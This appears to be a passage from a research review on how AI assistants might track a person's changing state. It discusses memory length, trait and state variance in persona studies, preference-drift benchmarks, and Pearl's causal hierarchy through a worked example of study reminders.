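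Nayebi's result applies only if such pairs occur in the task and the difference between them matters there. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly argues that a system may need to remember less to copy an expert's behaviour than to predict everything the expert sees. For example, an assistant that copies a tutor who sends every comment at nine in the morning doesn't need to estimate the student's state. In *Feasible cognition requires latent state*, Howard (2026) argues that intelligent behaviour under uncertainty requires estimating hidden states, but that the estimates help only if the system can detect the relevant differences and act on them.

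A system that has to remember something may not need to remember it for long. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that a system can predict well on average from a window of recent observations alone. For a process with n hidden states, a window of about (log n)/ε observations keeps the average error below ε, and some processes need a window of roughly that length. The student's case needs a far shorter window. If two assistants start with estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 and then see the same replies, their estimates will differ by less than one percentage point after five days. The past week's messages are therefore nearly as good as her whole history for estimating her present state.

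The assistant can still use the older messages to learn her probabilities. It needs less data to do this with an explicit state, provided the two-state model is roughly right. That model contains six probabilities, while an assistant that learned directly from five-day windows would need enough examples of each of the 32 patterns of curt and friendly replies. Sharan and colleagues show that the data needed for this direct method grow exponentially with the length of the window. A company with a million users might have enough data, but a single student sends a limited number of messages.

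Sharan and colleagues also warn that a good average can hide failures on the occasions when the distant past matters. The night of the second essay might be one of those occasions, and an assistant with a short memory could be wrong that night even if it was right on hundreds of ordinary evenings.

### What the estimate can be read from

The assistant in the example relied on a curt reply, but it could also use the student's calendar, her typing, a sleep tracker or her own answer to a question. These are only signs of her state, and an assistant can misread them. The student may have been curt because she was on a bus. Hou and colleagues describe a badminton player who hesitates because he is waiting for his partner's cue, and an assistant could mistake his hesitation for fatigue.

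They also warn that several interpretations of one recording use the same evidence. Suppose a mood detector and a stress detector both read the student's curt reply, and the assistant treats their outputs as two independent observations. Its estimated probability that she is rested would fall to 0.19 instead of 0.41, even though she sent only one message.

Biswas and colleagues distrust what people say about themselves because they estimate that conscious report is roughly a billion times narrower than the nerve firings behind it. They infer that acting on the body, for instance through sleep, is usually more efficient than reasoning with someone about a choice.

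Their figures compare firings with bits, where a bit is the information needed to settle one question with two equally likely answers. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, make the comparison properly by using bits for both. They estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second and that human behaviour uses about 10, which still leaves a gap of about eight orders of magnitude.

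However, the corrected version no longer applies only to self-report. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second covers behaviour in general: about 10 for a fast typist, 7 for an expert Tetris player and 5 for a champion at memorising binary digits. Speech, at 13 to 39 bits a second depending on the method, is if anything faster. If a channel this narrow could not reveal a person's state, neither could logs of what she clicks and types, which are the only other source of data on the platform that Biswas and colleagues study.

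A better argument for sensors is that the rate of 10 bits counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. For a typist, it counts which key she presses but not how hard she presses it or how long she pauses first. Those details are noise to anyone who wants only the text, but they may reveal that she is tired. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews a similar objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement.

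In the example, the assistant is trying to estimate only whether the student is rested or strained, not everything in her nervous system. She could report this in one word, and the report's usefulness depends on how often it is right. A curt reply is three times as likely when she is strained as when she is rested. If the assistant asks whether she is rested, and her answers are right more than three-quarters of the time in each state, a "no" is stronger evidence of strain than the curt reply was.

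Biswas and colleagues make a stronger case that a person's state affects her report. The student might say she is fine nine times in ten when rested and half the time when strained. "Fine" would then raise the estimated probability that she is rested from 0.68 to only 0.79, while "tired" would lower it to 0.30. An assistant can correct for a bias like this if it has an independent way to tell when she was strained, such as a sleep record. For their own platform, they are considering checking state estimates against short standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and stress, which are also self-reports.

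## Whether a fixed description can stand in for a changing person

An assistant could avoid the effort of keeping its estimate of the student's state up to date if a fixed description of her predicted her behaviour nearly as well. Whether it does depends on how much her behaviour varies and whether somebody could write down the pattern of that variation in advance.

### Trait, state and error

The split of behaviour into a stable level, a response to the situation and noise follows latent state-trait theory, a standard framework in personality psychology, which calls the three parts trait (τ), state (σ) and error (ε). If a researcher rates how confident the student's messages sound, τ is her usual confidence, σ includes the effect of a bad night, and ε includes a rater misreading a joke. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between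 people:

ICC = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε)).

Suppose stable differences between people have a variance, Var(τ), of 1, changes in people's states have a variance of 2, and measurement error has a variance of 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the variances are 1, 0 and 3, although states then have no effect. A low ICC can therefore mean that people change a lot or that the researcher measures them badly. It can also mean that the people in the sample are similar, because Var(τ) is then small however steady each person is.

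In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson argued that one person's behaviour varies so much from moment to moment that a trait is best understood as a distribution of states. On this view, an extravert is often outgoing and sometimes quiet. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) put the typical intraclass correlation (ICC) in Fleeson's work between 0.20 and 0.40.

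A fixed description can still be very useful at that level. With an ICC of 0.3, students' true stable levels would correlate at only about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) with their behaviour on a single occasion, but at about 0.96 with their average behaviour over 30 occasions, if the deviations were independent. A tutor could learn from the description how a student usually takes comments, but it could be a poor guide to how she will take tonight's.

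### How much the Reddit figure shows

Harry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in what people write online. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, with three posts from each user in three different forums. They extracted features from each post by matching its words against psychological word lists and, separately, by having the language model GPT-4o pick out patterns. GPT-4o then filled in standard questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which produced scores on 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average ICC, the share of variance that lies between persons, was 0.26 with the word lists and 0.28 with the patterns GPT-4o picked out, so 72 to 74 per cent of the variance was within persons.

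Much of that percentage seems to be measurement error. When the two methods scored the same posts on the same scale, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to different calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method scores everybody higher or spreads the scores more widely. If the methods were equally good and made independent errors, only about 6 per cent of the variance in each method's scores would come from something both measure.

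The two methods agreed much better, at 0.71, on the shape of a post's profile across the 26 scales. But much of that agreement may come from patterns that most people share. If nearly everyone scores higher on benevolence than on gambling, the profiles of two unrelated posts will also look alike.

Noise can also inflate the between-person share. An average of three posts still contains some noise, so users' averages differ even if the users don't. Suppose the scores were pure noise with a variance of 1. The users' averages would have a variance of 1/3, and a researcher who counted all of that variance as trait would get an ICC of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25. Harry and colleagues acknowledge this kind of inflation and call their 26 per cent a likely upper bound.

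Two of them, Harry and Feng, later corrected for it in *Personas Are Not People* and found an average ICC of 0.013 on the Big Five scales. Without the correction, a true value of 0.013 would appear as about 0.26, the original figure for the word lists. The correction also undermines the first paper's argument that noise would not produce such similar ICCs on 26 scales. With this many users, noise alone would produce an ICC of about 0.25 on nearly all of them.

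A between-person share near 1 per cent is far below what psychologists find when they measure people repeatedly. This is more likely because the scores reveal little about Reddit users than because those users have almost no stable character. The scores do contain some information. For example, posts in a forum for suicidal people scored higher on neuroticism with both methods. But as Harry and colleagues say, a forum combines a topic, an audience and a set of norms, so the difference may not come from the condition of the person posting. Studies like Fleeson's provide much stronger evidence of large within-person variation than Chameleon does.

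Harry and colleagues also tested whether language models adapt to a user's state. They put 127 questions to three models, each time with one of six profiles (such as "distressed and vulnerable" or "driven and assertive") or with none. Adding a profile changed the answers, but the choice of profile made little difference (p = 0.054), and the researchers call the models "state-blind". However, the prompt told each model to *be* the person in the profile, so the result shows that the models acted out different personas in much the same way, not how they would treat a distressed user. The similarity measure also compared overall meaning, so a yes and a no to "Should you report a friend who cheated on an exam?" could count as similar answers.

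A second test did present the profile as a description of the user. It examined reward models, programs that score answers during the training of other models. One scored identical answers 0.76 standard deviations higher when the user was distressed, and another scored them 1.12 lower.

### A proof about fixed personas

Harry and Feng also argue that a fixed persona must miss how a person's response to a situation differs from other people's, however detailed the persona is and however large the model that acts it out.

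Suppose the student rewrites for three hours after a mild comment and one hour after a harsh one, while a classmate does the reverse. Each of them averages two hours, and so does each kind of comment. Somebody who knew only these averages would forecast two hours every time and always be wrong by an hour. The error is called the interaction residual:

R = Y − (person's average) − (situation's average) + (overall average).

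For the student and the mild comment, R = 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1. Harry and Feng split R into two parts, R = m + Δ. The first part, m, is what one could predict from the person's type and demographics. For example, if anxious students generally do less after harsh comments, that tendency is part of m. The remainder, Δ, is specific to her. The proof then has five steps.

1. A fixed-persona system gives a language model a persona π and a situation X. Its output is some function f(π, X) plus random variation in the generated text.
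2. The interaction residual of the simulated behaviour therefore also depends only on π, X and random variation.
3. Assume that, among people of the same type and demographics, the persona contains no information about Δ. Harry and Feng call this the Key Assumption.
4. Assume that, among the same people, the situation a person is in contains no information about Δ either. This is the Context Exogeneity Assumption.
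5. Within each such group, nothing that goes into the simulated residual is related to Δ, so the two do not vary together. Across groups they don't either, because Δ averages zero in every group. The covariance between the simulated residual and Δ is exactly zero.

The last step also requires some technical conditions, mainly that the persona and the situation are independent once type, demographics and Δ are fixed.

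The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the Key Assumption. If a persona lists only the student's age, her course and her scores on a personality test, it probably contains nothing about how she in particular reacts to harsh comments, in which case a larger model wouldn't help. If the persona also included the sentence "She rewrites for hours after a mild comment and gives up early after a harsh one," it would still be fixed, but a model that read it could forecast both cases correctly. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's own behaviour across situations breaks the assumption. So the obstacle is missing information, which a researcher could supply by observing her in enough situations. An interview transcript falls somewhere in between, since she might mention only some of her reactions.

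Harry and Feng also give a limit for cases where the assumptions hold only roughly. If the persona reveals at most ε₁ of information about Δ and the situation at most ε₂, then

|Cov(R, Δ)| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where R is now the simulated residual and M is the largest size that either residual can have. This requires a further assumption, that knowing the persona hardly changes how much the situation reveals. The limit is also loose. The covariance can never exceed M² anyway, so the formula rules nothing out once the total leak reaches 1/8 of a natural unit of information, or about 0.18 bits. The answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question about the student could reveal more than that.

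As an alternative, Harry and Feng propose a system that stores a person's stable attributes along with a set of identities, such as parent or employee. A rule selects the identity that the situation activates, and the language model acts it out. The rule uses only the stored information and the situation, so one could call the stored information a persona, count the rule as part of f, and apply the same proof. Switching identities helps only if the system has information about how this particular person switches.

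The proof also leaves out time. The student got the same comment in both weeks, so a list of her reactions to different kinds of comment cannot explain why she rewrote one essay and abandoned the other. The list would need an entry such as "gives up after a harsh comment if she has slept badly", and the assistant would have to find out how she had slept. The description of how her state affects her could stay fixed, but the assistant would still need to estimate that state.

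### Testing the alternative

Harry and Feng compared three designs on the Chameleon users, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. The first gave the model a fixed description of each user, the second added the name of the forum, and the third gave it an identity selected for that user and forum. They measured how much of the simulated variation was between people and how well the simulated residuals tracked Δ.

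| | Between-person share | Average correlation with Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.013 | |
| Fixed persona | 0.909 | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona with forum name | 0.799 | 0.025 |
| Identity selected for each forum | 0.285 | 0.004 |

The simulated people with fixed personas behaved almost identically everywhere. The third design came closer to the real users' between-person share. It nearly matched them on extraversion (0.023 against 0.019) but was far off on agreeableness (0.574 against 0.009). The real share is a questionable target when the scores contain so much noise, because a program that rated every post at random would have a between-person share near zero and would beat all three designs.

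None of the designs recovered much person-specific signal, including the one that Harry and Feng built for the purpose. Their test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it can't rank the three. If only 6 per cent of the variance in the scores is signal, noise would also limit even a perfect simulation to a correlation of about 0.24. The third design would be expected to score near zero anyway, because it selected an identity from the user's type and the forum, and Δ is by definition what type and situation leave unexplained.

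Harry and Feng also tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, each of whom had rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. An advertisement about blood pressure did relatively worse among people who either trusted or distrusted the healthcare system than among those in between. This pattern consisted of six effects, all in the same direction. The fixed persona got the direction right for five of the six, but adding one neutral sentence about the advertisement reduced that to none, so the five matches mean little. The identity-based design got two of the six right. It also reproduced the overall effect of trust on ratings, but Harry and Feng had written a strong link between distrust and a "medical skeptic" identity into its rules.

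### What systems gain from tracking change

The best comparison between a fixed profile and a changing one comes from a task with much better data. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a person's next Amazon review of a book, film or album. The system converts each of the person's old reviews into a list of numbers, then subtracts a weighted average of the lists for similar customers who had reviewed the same item earlier. The result represents how this reviewer differs from others, with less influence from the item itself. A small neural network processes these differences in order and predicts the next one. The system then adds this prediction to the language model's prompt as a single artificial word.

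Li and colleagues compared each generated review with the real one using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on words that appear in the same order in both texts. A written summary of the person's history scored 0.214, a fixed numerical profile 0.219 and the full system 0.259. A plain average of the differences between the person's reviews and other people's scored 0.240, so about half of the full system's gain over the fixed profile came from subtracting other people's reviews and the rest from using the order of the differences. Order mattered more with longer histories. Among 500 people with at least 100 reviews each, the full system's lead over the plain average grew from 0.016 when both methods used 16 reviews to 0.031 when they used all of them.

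Using only the latest difference scored 0.222, worse than the plain average. Li and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a person's style drifts by g with each review and each review adds noise with standard deviation σ. With 15 past reviews, the average lags eight reviews behind the one to be predicted, so its expected squared error is 64g² + σ²/15. The latest review lags by one, so its expected squared error is g² + σ². The average is better whenever g is less than about 0.12σ. A fixed description can therefore beat an up-to-date but noisy estimate, which is a reason to combine them. Writing style drifts over months or years, so the result is weak evidence about changes within a day.

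*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a counselling system for motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps a client find their own reasons to change a habit. After every message, PUMA updates the probability that the client is at each of three stages: not considering change, considering it, or preparing for it. It then predicts how the client would react to each possible move, and picks one that should both reveal more about the client and bring them closer to change.

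With one of the two language models that Luo and colleagues tried, 75.9 per cent of PUMA's simulated clients reached the preparing stage, against 52 per cent for the best competing system. Removing the state estimate lowered PUMA's figure to 62.1 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 29 clients, so the drop amounts to about four clients.

The comparison was also set up in PUMA's favour. The simulated clients moved between the same three stages that PUMA tracks, and did so when the counsellor raised topics from their profiles. A language model judging counselling quality rated PUMA above the human counsellors, 4.37 to 3.85 out of 5, which is a reason to doubt its ratings. PUMA was not compared with a fixed profile or a plain memory store.

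The nearest thing to a fixed description was a language model with a long prompt, which had to identify the client's current stage in real counselling transcripts. It was right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for PUMA, a difference of about nine turns out of 427. The gap was wider when predicting the next stage on a second set of transcripts. PUMA was right 53.2 per cent of the time, and a larger model with a long prompt was right 43.0 per cent of the time. An explicit state seems to have helped more with predicting the client's next stage than with identifying the current one.

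### When an old description goes out of date

A correct description of a person can become wrong when the person changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models detect such changes. In one example, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the job but never the new preference. After six months of simulated conversation, a model has to choose which of five replies suits her now, and one of the wrong replies fits her old preference.

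The best of 25 models answered 52.8 per cent of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the low scores arose because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. Models had a consistent but small tendency to choose the reply that matched the old preference. This outdated reply made up 29.2 per cent of wrong answers, against 25 per cent if the errors had been spread evenly, and accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. In a version with shorter histories, where the preference had come up within the previous two weeks, the outdated reply made up 47.7 per cent of wrong answers.

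A smaller test with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, separates remembering from updating. On 200 questions, they scored 28.5 and 63.5 per cent with the full history, and 27.0 and 58.0 per cent with only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the second pair of scores by 22 and 11 points. The models often failed to infer the change even when they had the evidence for it. Three human annotators were given the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7 per cent of 60 questions.

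Plain memory did not solve the problem either. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given ten past messages picked by a search program instead of the full history, its score on changed preferences fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40 and 43 per cent. Such programs mostly look for messages that resemble the question, and a message about a new job doesn't resemble a question about how to give advice. Mem0, a program that extracts and stores memories as conversations arrive, scored about the same as the full history (19.9 against 19.3 per cent with GPT-4.1).

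Li and colleagues also measured how often real preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people named events they were planning and rated six preferences that each event might affect, once beforehand and again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In HorizonBench, 59 per cent of the questions concern a changed preference, so an assistant that kept its old description would probably do better in ordinary use than on the benchmark. An assistant that suspected a change could also ask the user, since one sentence from the user improved accuracy more than any memory method did.

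## When a model of a person needs causes and not only correlations

An accurate estimate of the student's state helps an assistant forecast her evening, but it doesn't show what a reminder would change. Biswas and colleagues therefore ask for a causal structure. They rely on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three levels. The table applies these levels to a reminder (X) and whether the student finishes the day's work (Y).

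| Level | Question about the student | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is she to finish on a day with a reminder? | P(Y \| X) |
| Intervention | How likely is she to finish if somebody makes sure that a reminder goes out? | P(Y \| do(X)) |
| Counterfactual | She got no reminder and didn't finish. Would she have finished with one? | P(Yₓ \| x′, y′) |

At the level of association, someone only observes which days have a reminder and how those days go. The notation do(X) means that someone intervenes to send the reminder, regardless of what would normally determine whether it is sent. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a firm that wants to double a price. The firm can't determine what would happen from its past sales data, because customers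 will react to the new price.

### Two hundred days of reminders

Suppose an assistant has observed the student on 100 days when she was rested and 100 days when she was strained. It sent most of its reminders on strained days, when she seemed to need them. The table shows the number of days she finished her work.

| | Reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
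| Strained | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All days | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Over all days, she finished less often with a reminder than without one, even though reminder days had the higher finishing rate within each state. The totals are misleading because the days with reminders were mostly strained days, when she was less likely to finish anyway.

To correct for this, the assistant can take her success rate in each state and weight it by how common that state is:

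P(Y | do(X)) = Σₛ P(Y | X, s) P(s).

With a reminder, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Without one, it gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Reminders therefore raise her chance of finishing by ten percentage points. (In a real record of 200 days, a difference of this size could still be luck, since its standard error is about seven points. The example treats the percentages as long-run rates.)

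The correction works only if the assistant has measured her state accurately. Suppose its record of her state is right on 80 per cent of days, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reminders and to her work. Adjusting for that record gives 54 per cent with a reminder and 66 per cent without, so reminders still look harmful. They begin to look helpful only when the record is right on about 94 per cent of days. A state estimate can therefore be accurate enough to improve a forecast but not to get even the direction of an effect right.

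A correlation can also make a harmful treatment look helpful. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe an imaginary population in which 74 per cent of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everybody took it, and 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in resistant people.

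When doctors make their own choices, about 44 per cent of patients survive, more than under either uniform rule, because the symptom leads doctors to patients whom the drug helps. Choosing whom to treat improves the outcome when the effect depends on a person's condition like this. Choosing when to remind the student based on her state doesn't help, because a reminder adds ten points in either state.

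### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues use structural causal models. Such a model lists variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Anyone with the complete model could answer questions at any of the three levels. In practice people only have data, and many models fit the same data.

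The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one level leave some questions at a higher level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that there are no exceptions between the first level, association, and the second, intervention. Without assumptions, facts about association never settle every question about intervention.

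The student's records illustrate this even if the assistant has measured her state perfectly. Suppose that reminders do nothing, that she finishes her work whenever her calendar is clear and never otherwise, and that the assistant happens to send reminders slightly more often on clear days. This could produce exactly the same table. More days of the same records would not distinguish the two explanations, but a record of her calendar would. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies such cases, in which several explanations fit one person's whole observed history but predict different effects from an intervention.

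The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of models that give the same answers to every lower-level question but, across each family, exponentially many different sets of answers to higher-level questions.

The theorem shows that data from a lower level must be supplemented, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that causal inference is impossible. Assumptions can supply part of what is missing, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that these go beyond the assumptions a purely associational analysis needs. The figure of ten points, for example, depends on the assumption that nothing except the student's state affects both the reminders and her work. Alternatively, the assistant could toss a coin each evening to decide whether to send a reminder. This would remove any link between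 the reminders and her calendar, but one student provides few evenings to learn from.

Even a perfect experiment leaves counterfactual questions open. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a trial in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. The results would be the same if the treatment did nothing or if it saved half of all patients and killed the other half. In the first case, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway. In the second, he would have lived without it.

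The student's case is less extreme. Suppose the coin tosses confirm that she finishes on 40 per cent of strained days with a reminder and 30 per cent without one. On one strained evening, she got no reminder and didn't finish. If reminders never stop her from finishing, then she finishes with or without one on 30 per cent of strained days, finishes only with one on 10 per cent, and doesn't finish either way on 60 per cent. This evening was among the 70 per cent on which she doesn't finish without a reminder, so the chance that a reminder would have led her to finish is 10/70, or about 14 per cent.

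But the coin tosses would give the same two rates if reminders rescued 40 per cent of strained days and spoiled another 30 per cent. The chance would then be 40/70, or about 57 per cent. To replay a past evening, as Biswas and colleagues require, an assistant needs an assumption about how reminders work, for instance that they never put her off. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's levels, makes the general point that one can compute counterfactuals only from the functions in a structural model or from known properties of those functions.

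### Which purposes need causes

Forecasting the student's days as they are does not require a causal model. Suppose her tutor knows only that the assistant sent a reminder today. The right forecast is 50 per cent. The causal figure of 65 per cent would be too high, because a reminder is a sign that she is probably strained.

However, the student's pattern of finishing will hold only while the assistant keeps sending reminders as it does now. If it starts sending one every day, she will finish on 65 per cent of days, and the tutor's forecast of 50 per cent will be wrong even though the student has not changed.

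An assistant that has to decide whether to send reminders needs the causal figure. With the assistant's current pattern of reminders, she finishes on 60 per cent of days. If it treated the raw comparison as an effect, it would stop reminding her, and she would finish on 55 per cent. If it always reminded her, she would finish on 65 per cent. *Position* (2024) argues that people who build predictive models often make the same mistake by acting as if the models were causal.

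Some decisions about the student don't require causal knowledge, because they don't affect her. A tutor deciding whether to reserve an hour for marking only needs to know whether the student is likely to submit an essay, since reserving the hour won't change whether she does.

The system that acts also does not need to contain the causal knowledge. In the reminder example, a program whose only rule is "always send a reminder" makes the best choice every day. Somebody had to find out that reminders help, but that could have been a designer who ran a trial. The argument for putting causal knowledge in the assistant is strongest when the assistant faces choices its designers could not work out in advance.

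### Causal knowledge that nobody wrote down

An assistant that handled such choices well might already have the causal knowledge, even if nobody had built it in. Biswas and colleagues cite a result of this kind, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). In that paper's setting, an agent sees some facts, makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Researchers then change the world through interventions and tell the agent what they changed. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average.

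Suppose a program bets each evening on whether the student will finish her work. A researcher announces that a reminder will go out today, but that with probability p a power cut will make finishing impossible. If she has a 65 per cent chance of finishing with a reminder and no power cut, her overall chance is 0.65 × (1 − p). A program that bets well will bet on "finish" while this exceeds one half, and switch to "not finish" when p passes about 23 per cent. The researcher sees only the bets, but can recover the 65 per cent by calculating 0.5/0.77. The bets therefore reveal the result of an intervention, sending the reminder, even if the program never stores that number.

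The proof combines many such switching points. If an agent makes the best decision under every local intervention (one that changes a variable without regard to the others) and every random mixture of them, then its decisions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that influences its score. This holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the state of the world. If the agent's decisions score slightly below the best possible, they determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak links and has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, called regret. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

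The theorem is hard to apply to a personal assistant. It covers decisions that don't affect the outcome they are about, such as bets and diagnoses, but a reminder is meant to affect the student. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such actions but haven't proved it. The theorem also assumes that the agent performs well whatever changes, including the student's sleep, deadlines and friendships. An assistant that copes with only some of those changes needs to have learned only some of the causes.

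The theorem also doesn't help an assistant become robust. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't determine what causes what, an agent can't learn the causal model from that data and so can't cope with all the changes.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that change their surroundings and must reach goals made up of several steps. They defined a world model as the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. To extract a probability, a researcher offers an agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "this action succeeds at most k times" and "it succeeds more than k times", and finds the k at which the agent's choice switches.

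If the agent reaches every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, then the extracted probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent that handles goals of up to 50 steps at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible agent must encode a probability of 0.4 to within about 0.10. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

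The assumptions are again demanding. The agent must see the complete state, there must be finitely many states, the probabilities must never change, and some series of actions must lead from any state to any other. Three of these assumptions fail for a student: her state is hidden, her habits change over time, and no series of actions can return her to an earlier year of study.

The result also requires goals with more than one step. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can choose perfectly without a world model, as the program that always sends a reminder does. The extracted model doesn't determine the causal order of things that happen at the same time. If the assistant records the late hour and the strain together, the model may not show whether the late hour strains her or the strain keeps her up. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly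 more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Nayebi shows that a similar result holds for agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. But when part of the state is hidden, good performance no longer guarantees that anyone can recover the true transition probabilities. Counterfactual questions can't generally be answered even when the agent sees the full state, because perfect knowledge of each action's effects doesn't determine what a different action would have done on the same occasion. An assistant could therefore choose reminders extremely well and still have no basis for working out how a past evening would have gone with a different reminder.

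Together, these theorems weaken the case for the word "explicit" in Biswas's list, because the causal knowledge they describe lies in the agent's decisions as a whole.

### How training for prediction can miss it

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) argues that training a network for prediction can lead it to represent something other than what it is supposed to model. Liu divides a simulated world into a "system", which the modeller cares about, and an "environment". The network compresses both into a single number and learns to predict that number's next value. If the environment changes more slowly than the system, or with less noise, the most predictable number may mostly describe the environment. An assistant trained this way to model a student might mostly track the university timetable.

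Liu proves that in some stable worlds every best linear summary depends more on the environment than on the system. A summary that follows only the system is still not optimal when more complex summaries are allowed, because allowing them can only lower the smallest achievable error. Liu also trained 2,695 small networks and measured what share of each network's sensitivity went to the system. The average was 0.49, and only 2.5 per cent of the configurations scored above 0.70. With 100 environmental variables, the best linear summary barely depended on the system, and its prediction error was 92 per cent lower than that of a summary that followed only the system.

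Liu calls this share "causal fidelity", but it has little to do with Pearl's levels. A network that gave equal weight to system and environment would score 0.5, so an average of 0.49 is not evidence that the small networks generally neglected the system. In the example that Liu uses to prove the theorem, the environment is the main cause of what the system does next, with a coefficient of −0.90 against 0.05 for the system's own previous value. A summary that tracks the environment therefore tracks the most important cause. If deadlines determine most of the student's evenings, an assistant should track her deadlines. A network with room for two numbers could represent both the system and the environment.

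Another of Liu's experiments is more relevant to assistants. It compared networks that learned to predict everything in a nonlinear simulation with networks that had to predict only the system. The environment came to dominate the first group in 55 per cent of cases and the second in 24 per cent. After Liu changed the environment, the first group's median error rose by 82 per cent, while the second group's did not change. Part of this difference may arise because the first group also had to predict the environment, which had become noisier. Still, the result is a reason to train an assistant on outcomes that concern the student and to test it after her circumstances change.

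Liu's results are compatible with those of Richens and Everitt because Liu's networks learned to predict in fixed conditions, whereas Richens and Everitt assume an agent that does well after every change. Good decisions under many different interventions are therefore strong evidence of causal knowledge, while low prediction error in familiar conditions is weak evidence.

### Why write the causes down

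If a neural network can have causal knowledge without a diagram, the case for an explicit diagram depends on what people can do with it. Suppose an assistant's diagram has an arrow from "working after midnight" to "abandoned draft", so the assistant proposes locking a student's laptop at midnight. The student can object that she works late *because* a draft is going badly. If she is right, the assistant's designers can correct the diagram, and the reason for locking the laptop disappears. She could tell a neural network the same thing, but it would be much harder to confirm that the network had stopped acting on its old assumption.

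An explicit model also makes it possible to tell when a question can't yet be answered. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure for determining whether a causal question can be answered from a set of stated assumptions and the available data. For the student, the procedure could show that her records aren't enough to determine whether reminders help unless somebody also records her calendar. A network trained to output a probability will normally output one whether or not the data are sufficient.

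*Position* adds that a causal model makes more assumptions than a predictive model with the same variables, but people can also prove it wrong in more ways. For example, the midnight arrow implies that locking the laptop would save some drafts, and the student could test this for a few weeks.

Richens and colleagues agree that black-box agents are hard to interpret, audit and correct, and they propose extracting the agent's world model as a remedy. But their guarantee covers only agents that already perform well on the relevant goals, so it is least useful for a mediocre assistant, whose assumptions most need checking.

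Language models may also reach correct answers by relying on familiar words. A model might conclude that reminders help because people often write that they do, regardless of what the 200 days of data show. *Vernier* (2026) describes a test that replaces the names of the variables in a causal question with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂ and leaves the numbers, the causal diagram and the correct answer unchanged. A system that reasons from the diagram should do equally well on both versions. If it does worse with the placeholders, it was relying on the names. Equal scores don't prove that a system understands the causes.

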